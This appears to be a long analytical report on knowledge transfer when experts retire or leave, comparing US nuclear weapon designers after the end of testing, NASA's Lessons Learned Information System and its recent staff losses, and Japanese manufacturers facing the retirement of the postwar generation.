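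The commission also saw that the end of the Cold War had affected three groups differently. Designers could no longer conduct nuclear tests, and weapons engineers no longer got experience putting new systems together. Technicians at the plants would use some techniques only rarely, because parts wear out at different rates. A single training program could not replace all these kinds of experience, and the commission doubted that the remaining experts had enough time to teach everyone the weapons complex would need to hire.

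The commission's most useful advice was for the laboratories to find new ways to judge whether their training worked and their designers were competent. Los Alamos and Sandia had each started a course for new staff, but neither had defined what success would look like. It also wanted retirees to help with teaching and peer review, and a paid reserve of former weapons workers whom the complex could recall, like the military reserves. Two years later, the federal panel that assessed the reliability, safety and security of the US stockpile (2001) still reported "deep morale and personnel problems".

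### What replaced the test?

Designers now spend much of their time judging whether an aging weapon will still work. "We are assessors," one of them told McNamara. They use several sources of evidence, some of which can prove a designer wrong more easily than others.

| Source of evidence | What can contradict the designer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation of a whole weapon | Only other calculations and old test data | Any new contact with a real explosion |
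| Fusion experiments with lasers | The energy and other quantities that instruments measure | The weapon itself |
| Subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction | Measurements of how the metal moves | The nuclear explosion |
| Inspection of weapons from the stockpile | The condition of the parts | Whether a change in a part would spoil the explosion |
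| Peer review by the other design laboratory | Another team's analysis | Mistakes that both laboratories make |

Simulation comes closest to covering the whole weapon. Hoagland's *Opening Statement*, NNSA testimony to the Senate, reports that Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer runs full three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons. But a designer can learn from a simulation only what follows from the physics its programmers included. A simulation that left out the lithium reaction, as the Bravo designers did, would still give the wrong answer on a faster computer.

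Laser fusion experiments at Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) are better at surprising designers the way a nuclear test could. The facility's director predicted that by late 2012 it would reach ignition, meaning that a fuel capsule would release more energy than the lasers put in. It didn't, and the Energy Department complained that year that the facility's shots fell short of what simulations had predicted, according to an essay by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson for the Institute for Advanced Study. The facility reached ignition in December 2022. In April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, about four times as much, NNSA's administrator told Congress (Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*).

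This history supports both sides. Scientists made a wrong prediction and spent ten years finding out how to do better, which is the kind of learning that tests used to provide. But the early failure shows that skilled people with excellent computers can be badly wrong about a fusion explosion they haven't tried. A designer's prediction about a modified weapon might contain a similar mistake, and without a test nobody would find out.

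Peer review becomes a weaker check as the reviewers share more methods and assumptions. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed, and tests showed whose designs worked. After US nuclear testing stopped in 1992, each had to check the other's work. The Chiles Commission found that they still had trouble sharing information and urged them to cooperate more. They need each other's data, but sharing methods and assumptions as well makes their reviews less independent.

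### What do the courses teach?

In 1996 Los Alamos started a course for new designers, the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS). Laird (2025), in *Learning the business*, describes it as a three-year program in which 10 to 15 students study for up to 20 hours a week. That is at most a year and a half of full-time study, a small part of the 5 to 10 years a designer needs, so most of the learning must happen on the job.

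Students spend much of the course on simulations, and their teachers want them to distrust the results. Joyce Guzik, one of the deans, says students should almost be able to work out the answer by thinking before they run the program, then check its result against a rough calculation. This is sensible training for people who may never see a program's prediction fail in a nuclear test. In the final year, each student writes a thesis on a present or possible future problem with a weapon and defends it before a panel that passes or fails them.

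The thesis partly answers the senior designer's question about who certifies the experts. If the task is to analyze a weapons problem to the satisfaction of experienced colleagues, the thesis is evidence at the third level, that successors performed a task. It can't show that the analysis is right. Some of those colleagues also arrived after the last nuclear test and are now teaching the next generation. John Scott, who leads the theoretical design division and teaches in the course, joined Los Alamos in 1998, according to IGCC's *John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs In*.

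Los Alamos has also started moving its classified teaching online. Until recently, almost none of it was. Gibson describes a course catalog, a record of what each employee has learned, and digital homework for TITANS. New members of the team designing the W93 warhead work through a selected set of documents with short tests. The staff who built the set estimate that it saves each person 55 hours of searching. With so many new staff, that leaves more time for learning to design, but the estimate doesn't measure whether anyone has learned.

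### Practice on new designs

Designers could get much more practice by designing a complete weapon, even if nobody tested it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favors modernizing the US arsenal, points out that two decades of studies had repeatedly recommended exercising the full set of skills, from design to production.

The main attempt in the 2000s to train new designers without tests was the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress began funding for fiscal year 2005. Teams from the two design laboratories competed to design it, and NNSA promoted the work partly as a chance for younger designers to learn from colleagues who had taken part in tests. In 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's design, largely because it was closer to a tested design. Congress then refused to fund the next stage, and the warhead was never built.

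The project gave designers practice in working through a whole design and defending it against a rival team, but they never found out what would have gone wrong in the factory. Livermore's design was chosen because it was closer to one that had been tested. When nobody can test, the safest design is the one that resembles an old, tested one, so a competition rewards designers for staying close to their predecessors' work. This practice helps them maintain the arsenal, but it teaches them less about judging an unfamiliar design.

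Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016. The program permanently requires NNSA to keep exercising every skill needed to conceive, design, certify, produce and deploy a weapon, and to pass those skills to a new generation. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* also requires NNSA to update a plan every year that covers stockpile responsiveness, the agency's workforce and its readiness to test. But the plan covers only what the agency intends to do, and much of the work is classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how many young designers have carried an idea through to working hardware.

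New weapons are giving designers more to do. The W93 is the first new warhead in nearly 30 years, and its engineers are recording their decisions as they make them. According to Williams, NNSA also set up a team in 2025 to demonstrate novel weapons within two years and deliver them within another two. NNSA has asked for $499 million for rapid and advanced capabilities in fiscal year 2027. If the team keeps to its schedule, a designer could follow several projects from start to finish in one career, as designers did during the years of nuclear testing. But the fast pace could leave experienced staff less time to explain their work.

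### Who is left to teach?

The Chiles Commission worried about designers who were between 50 and 65 because of their age, and those designers would now be 77 to 92. Someone who was 30 at the last test is now 64. The laboratories can still ask a few of these people to lecture, review theses or work part-time, but they can't expect most newcomers to work beside one of them for five years.

The figures for NNSA's federal staff are less alarming. Williams expects 1,992 full-time positions in fiscal year 2027 and says 16.6% of the staff will be eligible to retire at the end of fiscal year 2026. But the designers work for the contractors, so these figures are weak evidence of whether design skill is surviving.

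In February 2025, the Energy Department fired some of this federal staff, a group of NNSA employees who were still on probation, and within days withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals. Press reports put the original number at over 300, while the department said it was under 50. The episode probably had little direct effect on weapon design. But probationary employees are mostly recent hires, whom an agency with few mid-career staff most needs to keep, and some may have concluded that their jobs were less secure than they had thought.

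### Are the new designers worse, or just different?

Gusterson thought the training had weakened. In *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005), he followed three generations of weapon scientists and described how the youngest had fewer and poorer chances to learn. A senior designer had told him in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer program is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of their own judgment. McNamara likewise found that ending the tests had removed the main way Los Alamos renewed its knowledge and its experts.

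Designers at Livermore later told Gusterson that they were very confident in the stockpile, because experiments and simulations gave consistent results and designers largely agreed with one another. NNSA makes a stronger claim, and Williams credits its research with an unmatched understanding of how weapons perform and how plutonium ages. Gusterson's own view has softened, and in his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study he accepts that the new facilities improved the laboratories' grasp of basic physics and that Livermore found new forms of apprenticeship.

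Both sides have a stake in the answer. Older designers earned their standing through tests and may overrate what tests taught them. The laboratories took positions that would have protected their budgets. In the 1980s they insisted they couldn't do without testing. At a meeting with the energy secretary in May 1993, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before.

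The two judgments may also be about different skills. A young physicist today probably knows more than a 1980s designer about how plutonium ages, because the laboratories have since studied it more closely. The older designer had more practice at predicting whether a whole device would work and then seeing it tested. Inspecting a corroded part mainly requires the first skill, while designing a new warhead requires a lot of the second.

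Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, proposed replacing aging weapons with identical copies of tested designs. The laboratories instead modify weapons as they refurbish them, and rely on designers to judge whether the changes are harmless. Kidder's approach would have asked less of the designers, but it would also have given them less practice and required the plants to keep making every old material exactly as before. Y-12's trouble restarting production of its uranium alloy suggests that this might have been just as hard as maintaining the designers' judgment.

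### What could settle it?

The laboratories could ask new designers to predict the results of old tests without showing them the answers. There are plenty of tests to choose from, and Los Alamos staff have recently gone back to some of the earliest. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) lists two papers on why Bravo's designers were so wrong. But the computer programs that simulate weapons already fit past tests, so a designer could get the right answer from a program without understanding it. To avoid this, the laboratories could choose tests that were not used to adjust the program, or have the designer make a rough estimate by hand, as the TITANS teachers recommend.

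They could also have designers write down predictions before each new laser or subcritical experiment, and score the predictions over several years. If people trained since 1992 predicted the results as accurately as the few remaining veterans, and judged their own uncertainty as well, that would refute only part of the pessimists' case, because these experiments don't test the step from individual parts to a complete weapon.

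President Trump called for a return to nuclear testing in October 2025, although Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found no line for nuclear tests in the fiscal 2027 budget request. Even if testing resumed, a few tests would reveal little about how skilled a new generation of designers is. Suppose a poorly trained designer still predicts the yield to within 25%, the laboratories' old standard for a good prediction, seven times out of ten. That designer would have about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of meeting the standard in three tests in a row. A badly wrong prediction would be more informative, but it could come from a flaw in the program that a veteran would not have caught either. To separate the designer's skill from the program's accuracy, the laboratories would need many tests, with veterans and newcomers predicting each result independently.

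## Why did NASA managers seldom use the agency's lessons database?

Unlike weapon designers, NASA's engineers can still see whether a new design works. Since 1992 the agency has collected lessons from its projects in the Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS), first on paper and then online, so that teams can avoid repeating earlier mistakes. Government auditors examined LLIS in 2001 and 2012, and both times they found that NASA's project managers seldom used it.

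### How a lesson gets into LLIS

Bell's *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned* reproduces a typical entry, about the first test flight of the Orion crew capsule in 2014. After splashdown, the recovery team took more than seven hours to secure the capsule aboard a Navy ship. Some people who knew the plan had moved to other tasks, their replacements hadn't been briefed, and those photographing the heat shield weren't familiar with the camera. The entry describes the event, states the lessons and makes recommendations, one of which is to publish all the lessons from the recovery tests in a single document that people can find quickly.

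The agency's internal auditor sets out the procedure that NASA adopted in 2005 in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012):

1. An employee or project team submits a lesson, or a committee at one of NASA's centers identifies one itself.
2. The committee checks the lesson, with a subject expert if necessary, and writes a recommendation.
3. The center's data manager arranges clearance from the people responsible for export control, patents, legal matters and public affairs.
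4. A data manager at headquarters reviews the lesson.
5. A curator makes a last quality check and uploads it.

The committees were also supposed to feed the recommendations into training and engineering standards. An engineer who followed the standard would then apply the lesson without opening LLIS. But the auditors found that six of the ten centers didn't link lessons to their standards, and four had no committee. At those centers, a lesson from elsewhere would mainly help people who went looking for it.

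### What the two reviews found

Congress asked for the earlier review after NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter burned up because its navigation software mixed English and metric units. Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its engines too early, but investigators couldn't be sure because the lander couldn't send data during its descent. NASA had already learned the importance of such data from losing an earlier spacecraft, Mars Observer, as GAO's *NASA* (2002) points out.

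GAO sent a questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's program and project managers, and 115 replied (*Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process*, 2001). Of those, 27% had never heard of LLIS. In the previous two years, 43% had submitted nothing to it, 23% had submitted at least one lesson, and most of the rest didn't know. The managers learned mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues.

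The inspector general later surveyed the managers of 28 space projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011.

| | GAO, 2001 | NASA Office of Inspector General, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Searched LLIS | 45% in the past two years | 16 of 28 (57%) during the project |
| Contributed a lesson | 23% in the past two years | 12 of 28 (43%) during the project |
| Benefited from it | 17.5% had applied a lesson from it | 6 of 28 (21%) called it useful |

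The higher figures for 2012 don't show that LLIS had become more popular, because a project lasts longer than two years and its manager had more time to use the system. Eleven of the 28 managers also came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which contributed lessons more steadily than any other center. Ten of the 16 who had searched LLIS said it hadn't helped. One had found nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box".

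Both surveys probably missed some use, because they asked only managers. An engineer could look up a valve failure without telling the project manager, and 29% of the managers surveyed in 2001 didn't know how often their projects had searched LLIS.

Neither review compared mission outcomes, such as failures, delays or costs, between projects that used LLIS and those that didn't, so the evidence reaches only the second level, whether staff used the records. A simple comparison could also mislead, because careful managers are more likely both to search for old lessons and to succeed without them.

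### Testing the explanations

Many managers had trouble finding relevant lessons. In 2001 LLIS held more than 900 lessons on subjects from management to hardware, and one official took about two weeks to review them. Fifty-eight percent of the managers said NASA's systems seldom let them find the right lesson at the right time. NASA later improved the search and, in 2005, added a website that covered several databases at once, but managers were still complaining in 2012.

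Poor search probably discouraged people who had tried LLIS, but others had never heard of it. A manager who doesn't realize that a design repeats an old mistake also has no reason to search for that mistake. GAO therefore recommended sending important lessons to the people who needed them, as the Energy Department did by email. NASA now describes a service that notifies users of new lessons matching their interests, but only if they sign up. *Automatic Recall of Software Lessons Learned for Software Project Managers* (2021) proposes software that would find relevant lessons so that managers wouldn't have to search by hand.

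In 2002 GAO found that NASA never went back to check whether a lesson was still current, and ten years later some managers called the system outdated. Some old lessons were still useful. The Mars Observer lesson about sending data to Earth, for example, was still correct after several years. But without a later review, readers can't tell such a lesson from one about equipment that NASA no longer uses, so each of them has to make a check that one expert could have made for everyone.

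Some managers thought their spacecraft were too unusual for lessons to carry over to or from other projects. They were partly right, because a lesson about a one-of-a-kind instrument may never apply again. But projects with very different hardware can fail for similar reasons. A RAND study that GAO cites found that the causes of the two Mars losses had also appeared in other space projects. One manager didn't submit any lessons because the team had applied them to its next satellite, so other teams couldn't benefit from them.

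One manager told the inspector general that recording lessons was "essentially unfunded scope" on projects already short of time and money. Once a spacecraft launched, its team quickly broke up and moved to other work. This explains well why managers contributed so little to the database. It also partly explains why they seldom searched it, since reviewing 900 entries took so long.

The center budgets don't really test this explanation, though they seem to count against it. They supported the centers' lessons offices, so they didn't necessarily give project teams any more time. Between 2008 and 2010, headquarters gave JPL $70,000 for LLIS work, and JPL contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed five. That is $2,000 a lesson at JPL and about $94,000 at Glenn, but JPL also spent money of its own, and a NASA manager told the auditors that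 Glenn's money also paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency.

JPL also had an internal lessons process that covered all its projects, which probably explains its steady output better than the headquarters funding does. Only JPL and Glenn fully followed NASA's procedure, so following it wasn't enough to produce many lessons.

**Fear of admitting mistakes.** In 2001 many managers wrote that colleagues wouldn't share failures for fear of looking like bad managers. "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up", one said. The inspector general didn't list fear among the reasons in 2012, but frightened managers might not have admitted it to an auditor. Fear may explain why managers didn't contribute lessons, but it is a poor explanation for why they didn't search the database, because reading about someone else's mistake doesn't put a manager's career at risk.

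**Weaker requirements.** Until 2007 NASA told managers to contribute lessons throughout a project. The policy it issued that year required them to do so only at the end, by which time the original manager might have left. The auditors thought this had contributed to the decline of LLIS, but their own figures suggest otherwise:

| Year | Lessons added |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 87 |
| 2006 | 20 |
| 2007 | 21 |
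| 2008 | 20 |
| 2009 | 23 |
| 2010 | 94, including 78 from Kennedy Space Center about the Space Shuttle |

Submissions dropped in 2006, before the policy changed. Two centers, Ames and Dryden, had supplied 54 of the lessons in 2005 and then added only four in the next five years. They may have cleared a backlog when NASA introduced its formal procedure. A stricter rule would probably have made little difference, because only ten of the 28 managers in the later survey knew what the existing rule required. In 2009 the Chief Engineer and the head of safety urged teams to record lessons right after finishing major work. The Chief Engineer later admitted that this hadn't measurably improved the centers' use of the system.

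Lack of time is the best-supported explanation for the shortage of contributions. Managers probably searched the database so little because their colleagues were a better source. A colleague who has worked on a similar mission knows which details matter and can answer follow-up questions. When GAO asked how NASA could improve, managers most often suggested mentoring. However, managers knew much less about lessons from other centers than about those from their own. A database would help most with lessons from other centers, because a manager's colleagues are least likely to know them.

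### Was it worth the money?

NASA spent $782,000 on LLIS activities in fiscal year 2011, and the inspector general doubted that this was a prudent investment. The Chief Engineer replied that the benefits of sharing lessons are hard to quantify, that LLIS was only one of NASA's tools, and that its monthly usage justified the cost, but the auditors remained skeptical.

The usage figures are weak evidence of how often NASA managers use LLIS, because the database is open to the public. NASA says the database has thousands of visitors a month from fields that include education and manufacturing, so many of them may not work on NASA projects.

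A better defense of LLIS is that it costs little compared with the losses it might prevent. Running it cost $750,000 a year, and Mars Climate Orbiter cost $75 million to develop, so LLIS would pay for itself if it had a 1% chance each year of preventing a loss of that size. But the Chief Engineer didn't show that it had prevented any, and NASA lost both Mars spacecraft after LLIS had been online for about five years. NASA could also have spent the money on mentoring, which the managers preferred.

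### Chief Knowledge Officers and storytelling

In January 2012 NASA's safety advisory panel recommended that the agency appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer to coordinate how it recorded and shared lessons, and the Chief Engineer agreed. A November 2013 policy created similar posts at the centers and in the headquarters divisions that run missions. Each center runs its own program, and the Chief Knowledge Officer coordinates them.

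NASA also began a review, planned for twice a year, in which specialists called knowledge referees look for the most widely useful 5% of lessons in accident reports, project reviews and LLIS. They propose these lessons for policies, technical standards and training, which would reach engineers who never search for them. However, the slides describing the review still list finding knowledge, and measuring whether knowledge programs work, among NASA's "big challenges".

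NASA also passes on lessons in person. Its training academy, APPEL, has taught project managers with case studies and published short stories by senior managers, including one about when to say no. At its three-day Masters Forums, practitioners described their own projects to one another. About 20% of NASA's managers attended another annual gathering, the Project Management Challenge, until the agency ended it in 2012. More recently, the chairman of the board that investigated a spacewalk accident has given talks about its lessons. *How to Get Your Knowledge Known* (Bell, 2024) lists these talks alongside a podcast, webinars and videos.

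Such events suit the way managers already learn, because listeners can question the person who was there. But they reach only the people who attend, and in 2001 most managers didn't name the academy as a main source of lessons either. Talks also can't replace practice. Ed Hoffman, then the academy's director, wrote in NASA's ASK Magazine in about 2013 that half the workforce could retire and that young staff had fewer chances than earlier generations to get hands-on experience.

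### Could AI make the lessons easier to use?

Michael Bell, the Chief Knowledge Officer at Kennedy Space Center, proposed several AI tools in 2024. One would search the lessons from a spreadsheet, another would pick out the best results, and a chatbot would ask what a user needed and recommend material. The chatbot is the most promising because a manager could describe a design to it in ordinary words. Bell's slides don't include any tests of whether the tools found the right lessons.

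Bell also had ChatGPT turn a lesson about tracking software requirements into a story. The lesson recommends managing these requirements within a project's existing process. The story begins "Once upon a time in the vast cosmos" and ends with a moral about embracing established wisdom, which is too vague for an engineer to apply. A newer model would write a better story, but a reader still couldn't use it to find out what the original entry left out.

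AI can find only the lessons that people submit. Apart from Kennedy's Shuttle entries, NASA's centers added about 20 lessons a year between 2006 and 2010, far fewer than an agency that size must have learned. AI could help more by drafting entries from project reviews and accident reports for engineers to correct. This would reduce the unfunded work that managers complained about.

NASA has since built an AI tool called Holy Grail that gathers data for flight controllers, according to FedScoop. The controllers still have to judge for themselves whether to go ahead with an operation. A lessons tool could work the same way, showing relevant failures to a team preparing for a design review, while the team can still change the design.

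### NASA's staff losses in 2025 and 2026

GAO reported in July 2026 that NASA had lost more than 4,000 civil servants, about 22% of the total, by that January. Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which manages nine of NASA's major science projects, lost 34%. JPL, whose employees work for Caltech and aren't civil servants, laid off about 855 people in 2024 and about 550 more, roughly 10% of its staff, in October 2025. JPL had contributed lessons more steadily than any other center, and it was losing many of the people who could write them.

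The Planetary Society's *2025 Workforce losses at every NASA center* says NASA approved resignations seemingly without considering people's skills. A knowledge-loss risk score could have helped NASA decide whom to persuade to stay, if managers had calculated it before the resignation offers went out.

While staff were leaving, NASA's knowledge office ran a webinar called *Sustaining Knowledge Through Transitions* (2025). In one exercise, participants had to say how they would preserve the knowledge of a specialist who had 28 years at the agency and only four to six hours available. The options included a letter to the successor, a video interview, a checklist and a list of contacts. In that time, an interviewer using the critical decision method could cover two or three difficult incidents. A list of contacts would take much less time and might be more useful if the specialist's main skill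 was knowing whom to ask.

NASA's *Sustaining Knowledge Through Transitions Guide* (2025) tells leaders to ask what will break when someone leaves, but concedes that each person's breadth of experience "cannot be replaced". The guide asks teams where they could store their lessons but doesn't mention the lessons database, LLIS, although NASA's knowledge management page still makes the Chief Knowledge Officer responsible for maintaining it.

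GAO found that the losses affected 25 of NASA's 36 major projects. Most of those projects gave the work to their remaining staff. DAVINCI, a mission to Venus, lost key managers and engineers and had to scale back its risk-reduction work in 2025, but later recovered its staffing. GAO warned that the full effects had yet to appear. A few years earlier, staff shortages in critical posts helped delay the Psyche asteroid mission by a year, and its development costs rose by about $132 million before it launched in 2023.

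In February 2026 NASA's administrator ordered the agency to rebuild its in-house skills, take back work from contractors and develop mentoring across generations. The following month NASA announced a program to recruit technical staff for two-year terms that can become permanent. These recruits can fill vacant posts, but many of the people who could have mentored them have already left.

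## What happened when Japan's postwar generation reached retirement age?

Japanese manufacturers could foresee their mass retirements decades ahead, while NASA had only months to prepare for the departures of 2025. In 2005 Japan had about 6.9 million people born between 1947 and 1949, according to *Mass Retirement May Lead to Loss of Technical Skills* (Tanaka, 2005), and many were skilled production workers. Most companies made their staff retire at 60, so the first of this generation would leave in 2007. People called the expected loss of workers and skills the "2007 problem".

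*Skill Transfer, Employment and Training as the Baby Boomers Retire* (Kubota, 2006) traces the name to 2003, when an executive at the software company CSK coined it after a series of failures in bank computer systems. The failures happened partly because few engineers still understood the old systems, and those who did would soon retire. Manufacturers had worried about losing skills since the 1990s, and the name added a date for when they could expect the loss.

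### What did firms expect to lose?

Fujitsu (2005) warned that Japan would probably stop being a "manufacturing superpower" if nothing changed. In a government survey for fiscal year 2004, 30.5% of manufacturers were worried about 2007, and among chemical companies the share was 47.8%. A year later the share of all manufacturers was 41.1%, according to the union leader Maeda (2007). In a Cabinet Office survey published in 2005, about 58% of manufacturers expected passing on skills to become harder, according to the Finance Ministry's *Effects of the Baby Boomers' Retirement on Companies and Communities*.

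But many firms saw advantages in the retirements. *Mandatory Retirement of Baby Boomers and Human Resource Strategies of Business Firms* (Mitani, 2008) reports a survey of 1,237 firms, most of which had no particular connection to manufacturing skill. More firms in the survey expected lower wage bills than expected trouble passing on skills, and about a third expected no effect because they employed few people of that age.

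The skills at risk took years to learn. Kubota cites a 1996 study of manufacturers around Osaka, where workers needed 6 to 10 years to learn to scrape the sliding surfaces of machine tools to a precise finish by hand. Straightening steel bridge parts with heat took 11 to 15 years to learn, because the worker had to predict how the heat would bend the metal.

Kubota saw the shortage of young workers to teach as a bigger problem than the retirements. In 2004, manufacturing employed 1.45 million people aged 55 to 59 and another 1.45 million aged 50 to 54, who would stay for several more years. Most of the younger group had worked long enough to be fully skilled. None of the five worried manufacturers Kubota interviewed said the two groups differed in skill, although some thought the older one had broader experience and a better grasp of basic principles. But manufacturing had only 710,000 workers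 aged 20 to 24, because firms had cut hiring, laid off mid-career staff and replaced permanent employees with temporary ones.

### Keeping workers past 60

The economist Atsushi Seike pointed out that companies had set the retirement age themselves and could change it. His *Japan's Baby Boomers and the Year 2007 Problem* (2005) explains how an amended law on older workers' employment pushed them to do so. From April 2006, a company with a retirement age below 65 had to raise it, abolish it, or offer staff continued employment after they reached it. These measures had to cover staff up to age 62 at first, 63 from April 2007, 64 from April 2010 and 65 from April 2013. Someone born in June 1947 could therefore expect to work until 2011, and someone born in June 1949 until 2014.

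By June 2008, 96.2% of the firms the government surveyed had complied, according to Japanmarkt (2009). Of these, 85.4% chose continued employment, 12.5% raised the retirement age and 2.1% abolished it. Continued employment was popular because it let a company keep its retirement age of 60 and rehire people more cheaply, usually on one-year contracts. Japan Labor Review's *Employment of Older Persons* (2008) puts the pay cut at about 50% to 60% in many cases, while Japanmarkt reports an average of 20% to 25%.

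Companies could also set criteria for rehiring. Companies worried about losing skills tended to keep only their most skilled people, much as a manager using knowledge-loss risk scores might.

The law also made an existing practice more common. A 2006 study by Nagoya City University and the Development Bank of Japan found that 74% of firms with a retirement age already extended employment or rehired retirees, and predicted that a labor shortage was unlikely to be a serious problem in the short term.

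### How Mitsubishi Heavy Industries taught machining

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which builds ships, aircraft and power plants, hired heavily in the early 1970s and then cut recruitment for ten years after the first oil shock. By 2005, half of its 13,000 skilled workers were due to retire within ten years, and very few were in their late thirties or forties.

According to Tanaka, one of its divisions opened a school in Sagamihara, near Tokyo, in January 2001. The school's founder, Minoru Muto, had risen from the factory floor. Customers had been complaining more often, and Muto concluded that younger staff lacked basic knowledge and overlooked details. The first course taught machining, which is cutting metal parts to shape.

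The school took only four trainees from each department and trained them for six months. They already had 9 to 13 years of experience, and most were probably around 30, just younger than the missing generation. A veteran taught each trainee one-to-one, first the principles in a classroom and then the work itself in the workshop. Trainees wrote a report every day, and some produced more than 300 pages.

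This design seems sensible. The trainees already knew the ordinary work, so the veterans could concentrate on teaching them what they had missed. The daily reports would show a teacher what a trainee had misunderstood, and they left a written record in the trainee's own words. Some supervisors at first resisted releasing people because the factory was short of staff, but more of them came to see the value of the training.

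By 2005 the school had added courses in engine building, welding and vehicle assembly, but had only 12 students. The company was about to lose some 650 skilled workers a year. It had begun setting up similar schools across its divisions in 2004, but teaching one-to-one on this scale would have taken many veterans away from production. Tanaka gives no results for the graduates, so the evidence doesn't show whether they could machine difficult parts as well as their teachers.

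### Other ways of passing on skills

Ishikawajima-Harima Heavy Industries (IHI) opened a training center at a jet engine plant in May 2001, where new recruits spent Wednesday afternoons for a year learning seven trades. Tanaka reports that the time workers needed to earn the first-grade certificate in a national skills test fell from twelve years to eight. But the center had been open for only four and a half years, so even its first recruits could not have taken eight years to earn the certificate. The figure must be a projection or come from older staff who took the plant's advanced classes.

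From October 2001, Hitachi listed the skills that each manufacturing process needed, then filmed them or wrote them down with exact figures. Designers who saw the material sometimes changed a product so that the factory had fewer difficult jobs. Kawasaki Heavy Industries standardized 85% of the work at its Akashi plant so that anyone could do it after a little training. Workers still had to learn the other 15%, including casting, coating and some machining, by watching veterans.

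A government project that began in 2001 to turn craft skills into databases and software met the same limit. Kubota writes that some skills were hard to convert and that people had to pass these on in person.

Several companies gave their best workers titles, partly to make colleagues value their skills. Nippon Steel's Yawata works had 23 "Tetsujin", or iron masters, and Komatsu had 11 holders of its highest rank. IMF JC's *Where Are the Baby Boomers Going?* (2007) describes a scheme at Sumitomo Electric that also named successors, so its masters had someone to teach as well as a title.

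Toyota began rehiring skilled workers part-time in 2001, up to the age of 63, to teach younger staff. It also opened a Global Production Center in Japan, where Toyota employees from around the world learned from experts and multimedia materials. According to Japanmarkt (2006), the 2007 problem was not the reason Toyota built the center, so the center is weak evidence of how firms responded to the retirements.

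The government helped smaller firms too. It set up support centers, subsidized training and sent highly skilled workers out as instructors, according to the Health, Labour and Welfare Ministry's *White Paper on Health, Labour and Welfare* (2007).

### Why did the break not come in 2007?

Most of the generation kept working. In an August 2008 survey, only 20.6% of them said they had stopped, according to Kohlbacher (2010), in *Baby Boomer Retirement*. The number of regular employees aged 60 to 64 rose by 80.8% between 2005 and 2009, partly because an unusually large generation was entering that age group. But the share of men aged 60 to 64 in the labor force also rose, from 70.9% in 2006 to 76.5% in 2009.

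The transfer programs may have worked, or keeping veterans on may only have postponed the loss of their knowledge. The lack of disruption in 2007 could have happened either way, because factories that still had their veterans had not yet had to run without them. Kubota had predicted in 2006 that the new law would delay the problem by at least two years.

The extra years would help only if firms used them for teaching, and the terms of rehiring sometimes made that difficult. A rehired worker might have to report to a former subordinate, which is awkward in companies that rank people by seniority. Kohlbacher writes that many therefore preferred to move to another department or a subsidiary. Those who moved stayed on the payroll but no longer worked beside the people who needed their skills.

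### What happened as the generation passed 65, 70 and 75?

If the programs had worked, fewer firms should have reported trouble as veterans finally left. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), a public research body, has collected most of the evidence. Its reports include *Survey on Training the Skilled Workers at the Core of Manufacturing* (2012), Business Labor Trend's *Hiring, Retaining and Training Staff for Smooth Skill Transfer* (2019) and *More Than 90% of Manufacturers Value Skill Transfer* (2026).

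| Year | Age the generation reached | What manufacturers reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 58–60 | 51.6% of sites had a problem passing on skills |
| 2012 | 63–65 | 60.2% of firms said training of core skilled workers was going badly |
| 2016 | 67–69 | 54.7% of sites had a problem passing on skills |
| 2018 | 69–71 | 53.8% of firms said skill transfer was going badly |
| 2025 | 76–78 | 65.6% of firms said skill transfer was going badly |

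The figures JILPT compares for 2007 and 2016 barely changed, even though the whole generation passed 65 in between. So there was no sudden disruption, but firms hadn't solved the problem either.

The decline between 2018 and 2025 looks larger, and it changes little when the 2018 results are limited to the industries in both surveys. The 2025 survey left out several, including chemicals, textiles and printing. In the industries covered by both, about 44% of firms said skill transfer was going well in 2018, against 33.3% in 2025. The share fell among firms of every size, so a different mix of large and small firms doesn't explain the decline.

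Changes in other answers are harder to interpret. In the same industries, the share of firms that kept older staff on to pass on skills fell from about 70% to 54.8%, perhaps because fewer had such staff left to keep. The share that documented or digitized skills also fell, from about 51% to 31.2%, even though digital tools had become cheaper and better, so part of the change may be due to different firms replying.

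The 2018 survey is also a rough test of the two explanations. Firms where skill transfer was going badly were about as likely to keep older workers (71%) as firms where it was going well (69%). The successful firms were more likely to document skills (57% against 44%). The biggest difference was in hiring. Among firms that had recruited production staff successfully over the previous five years, 83% said skill transfer was going well, against 19% of those that had recruited badly. Well-run companies probably do better at hiring, documentation and teaching alike, so these figures don't prove that any one of them caused the success. But they suggest that keeping a veteran doesn't help much without someone to teach, as Kubota had argued.

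The number of manufacturing workers under 35 fell from 3.84 million in 2002 to 2.58 million in 2025, while the number aged 65 or over rose from 580,000 to 850,000, according to the Health, Labour and Welfare Ministry's *2026 White Paper on Manufacturing*. The postwar generation was 76 to 78 by 2025, so most of these older workers must belong to later generations. Firms have responded to each new group of retirements by keeping people longer, but they have fewer young workers to follow them. In 2025, 63% of the firms worried about the future of skill transfer cited skilled workers aging or leaving, and 57% couldn't recruit young people.

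A shortage of instructors adds to the difficulty. Among manufacturing sites that had trouble training staff, 62.8% said they lacked instructors. The metalworking company Sanpu Seimitsu now counts teaching in veterans' performance reviews and rewards younger staff for learning new tasks.

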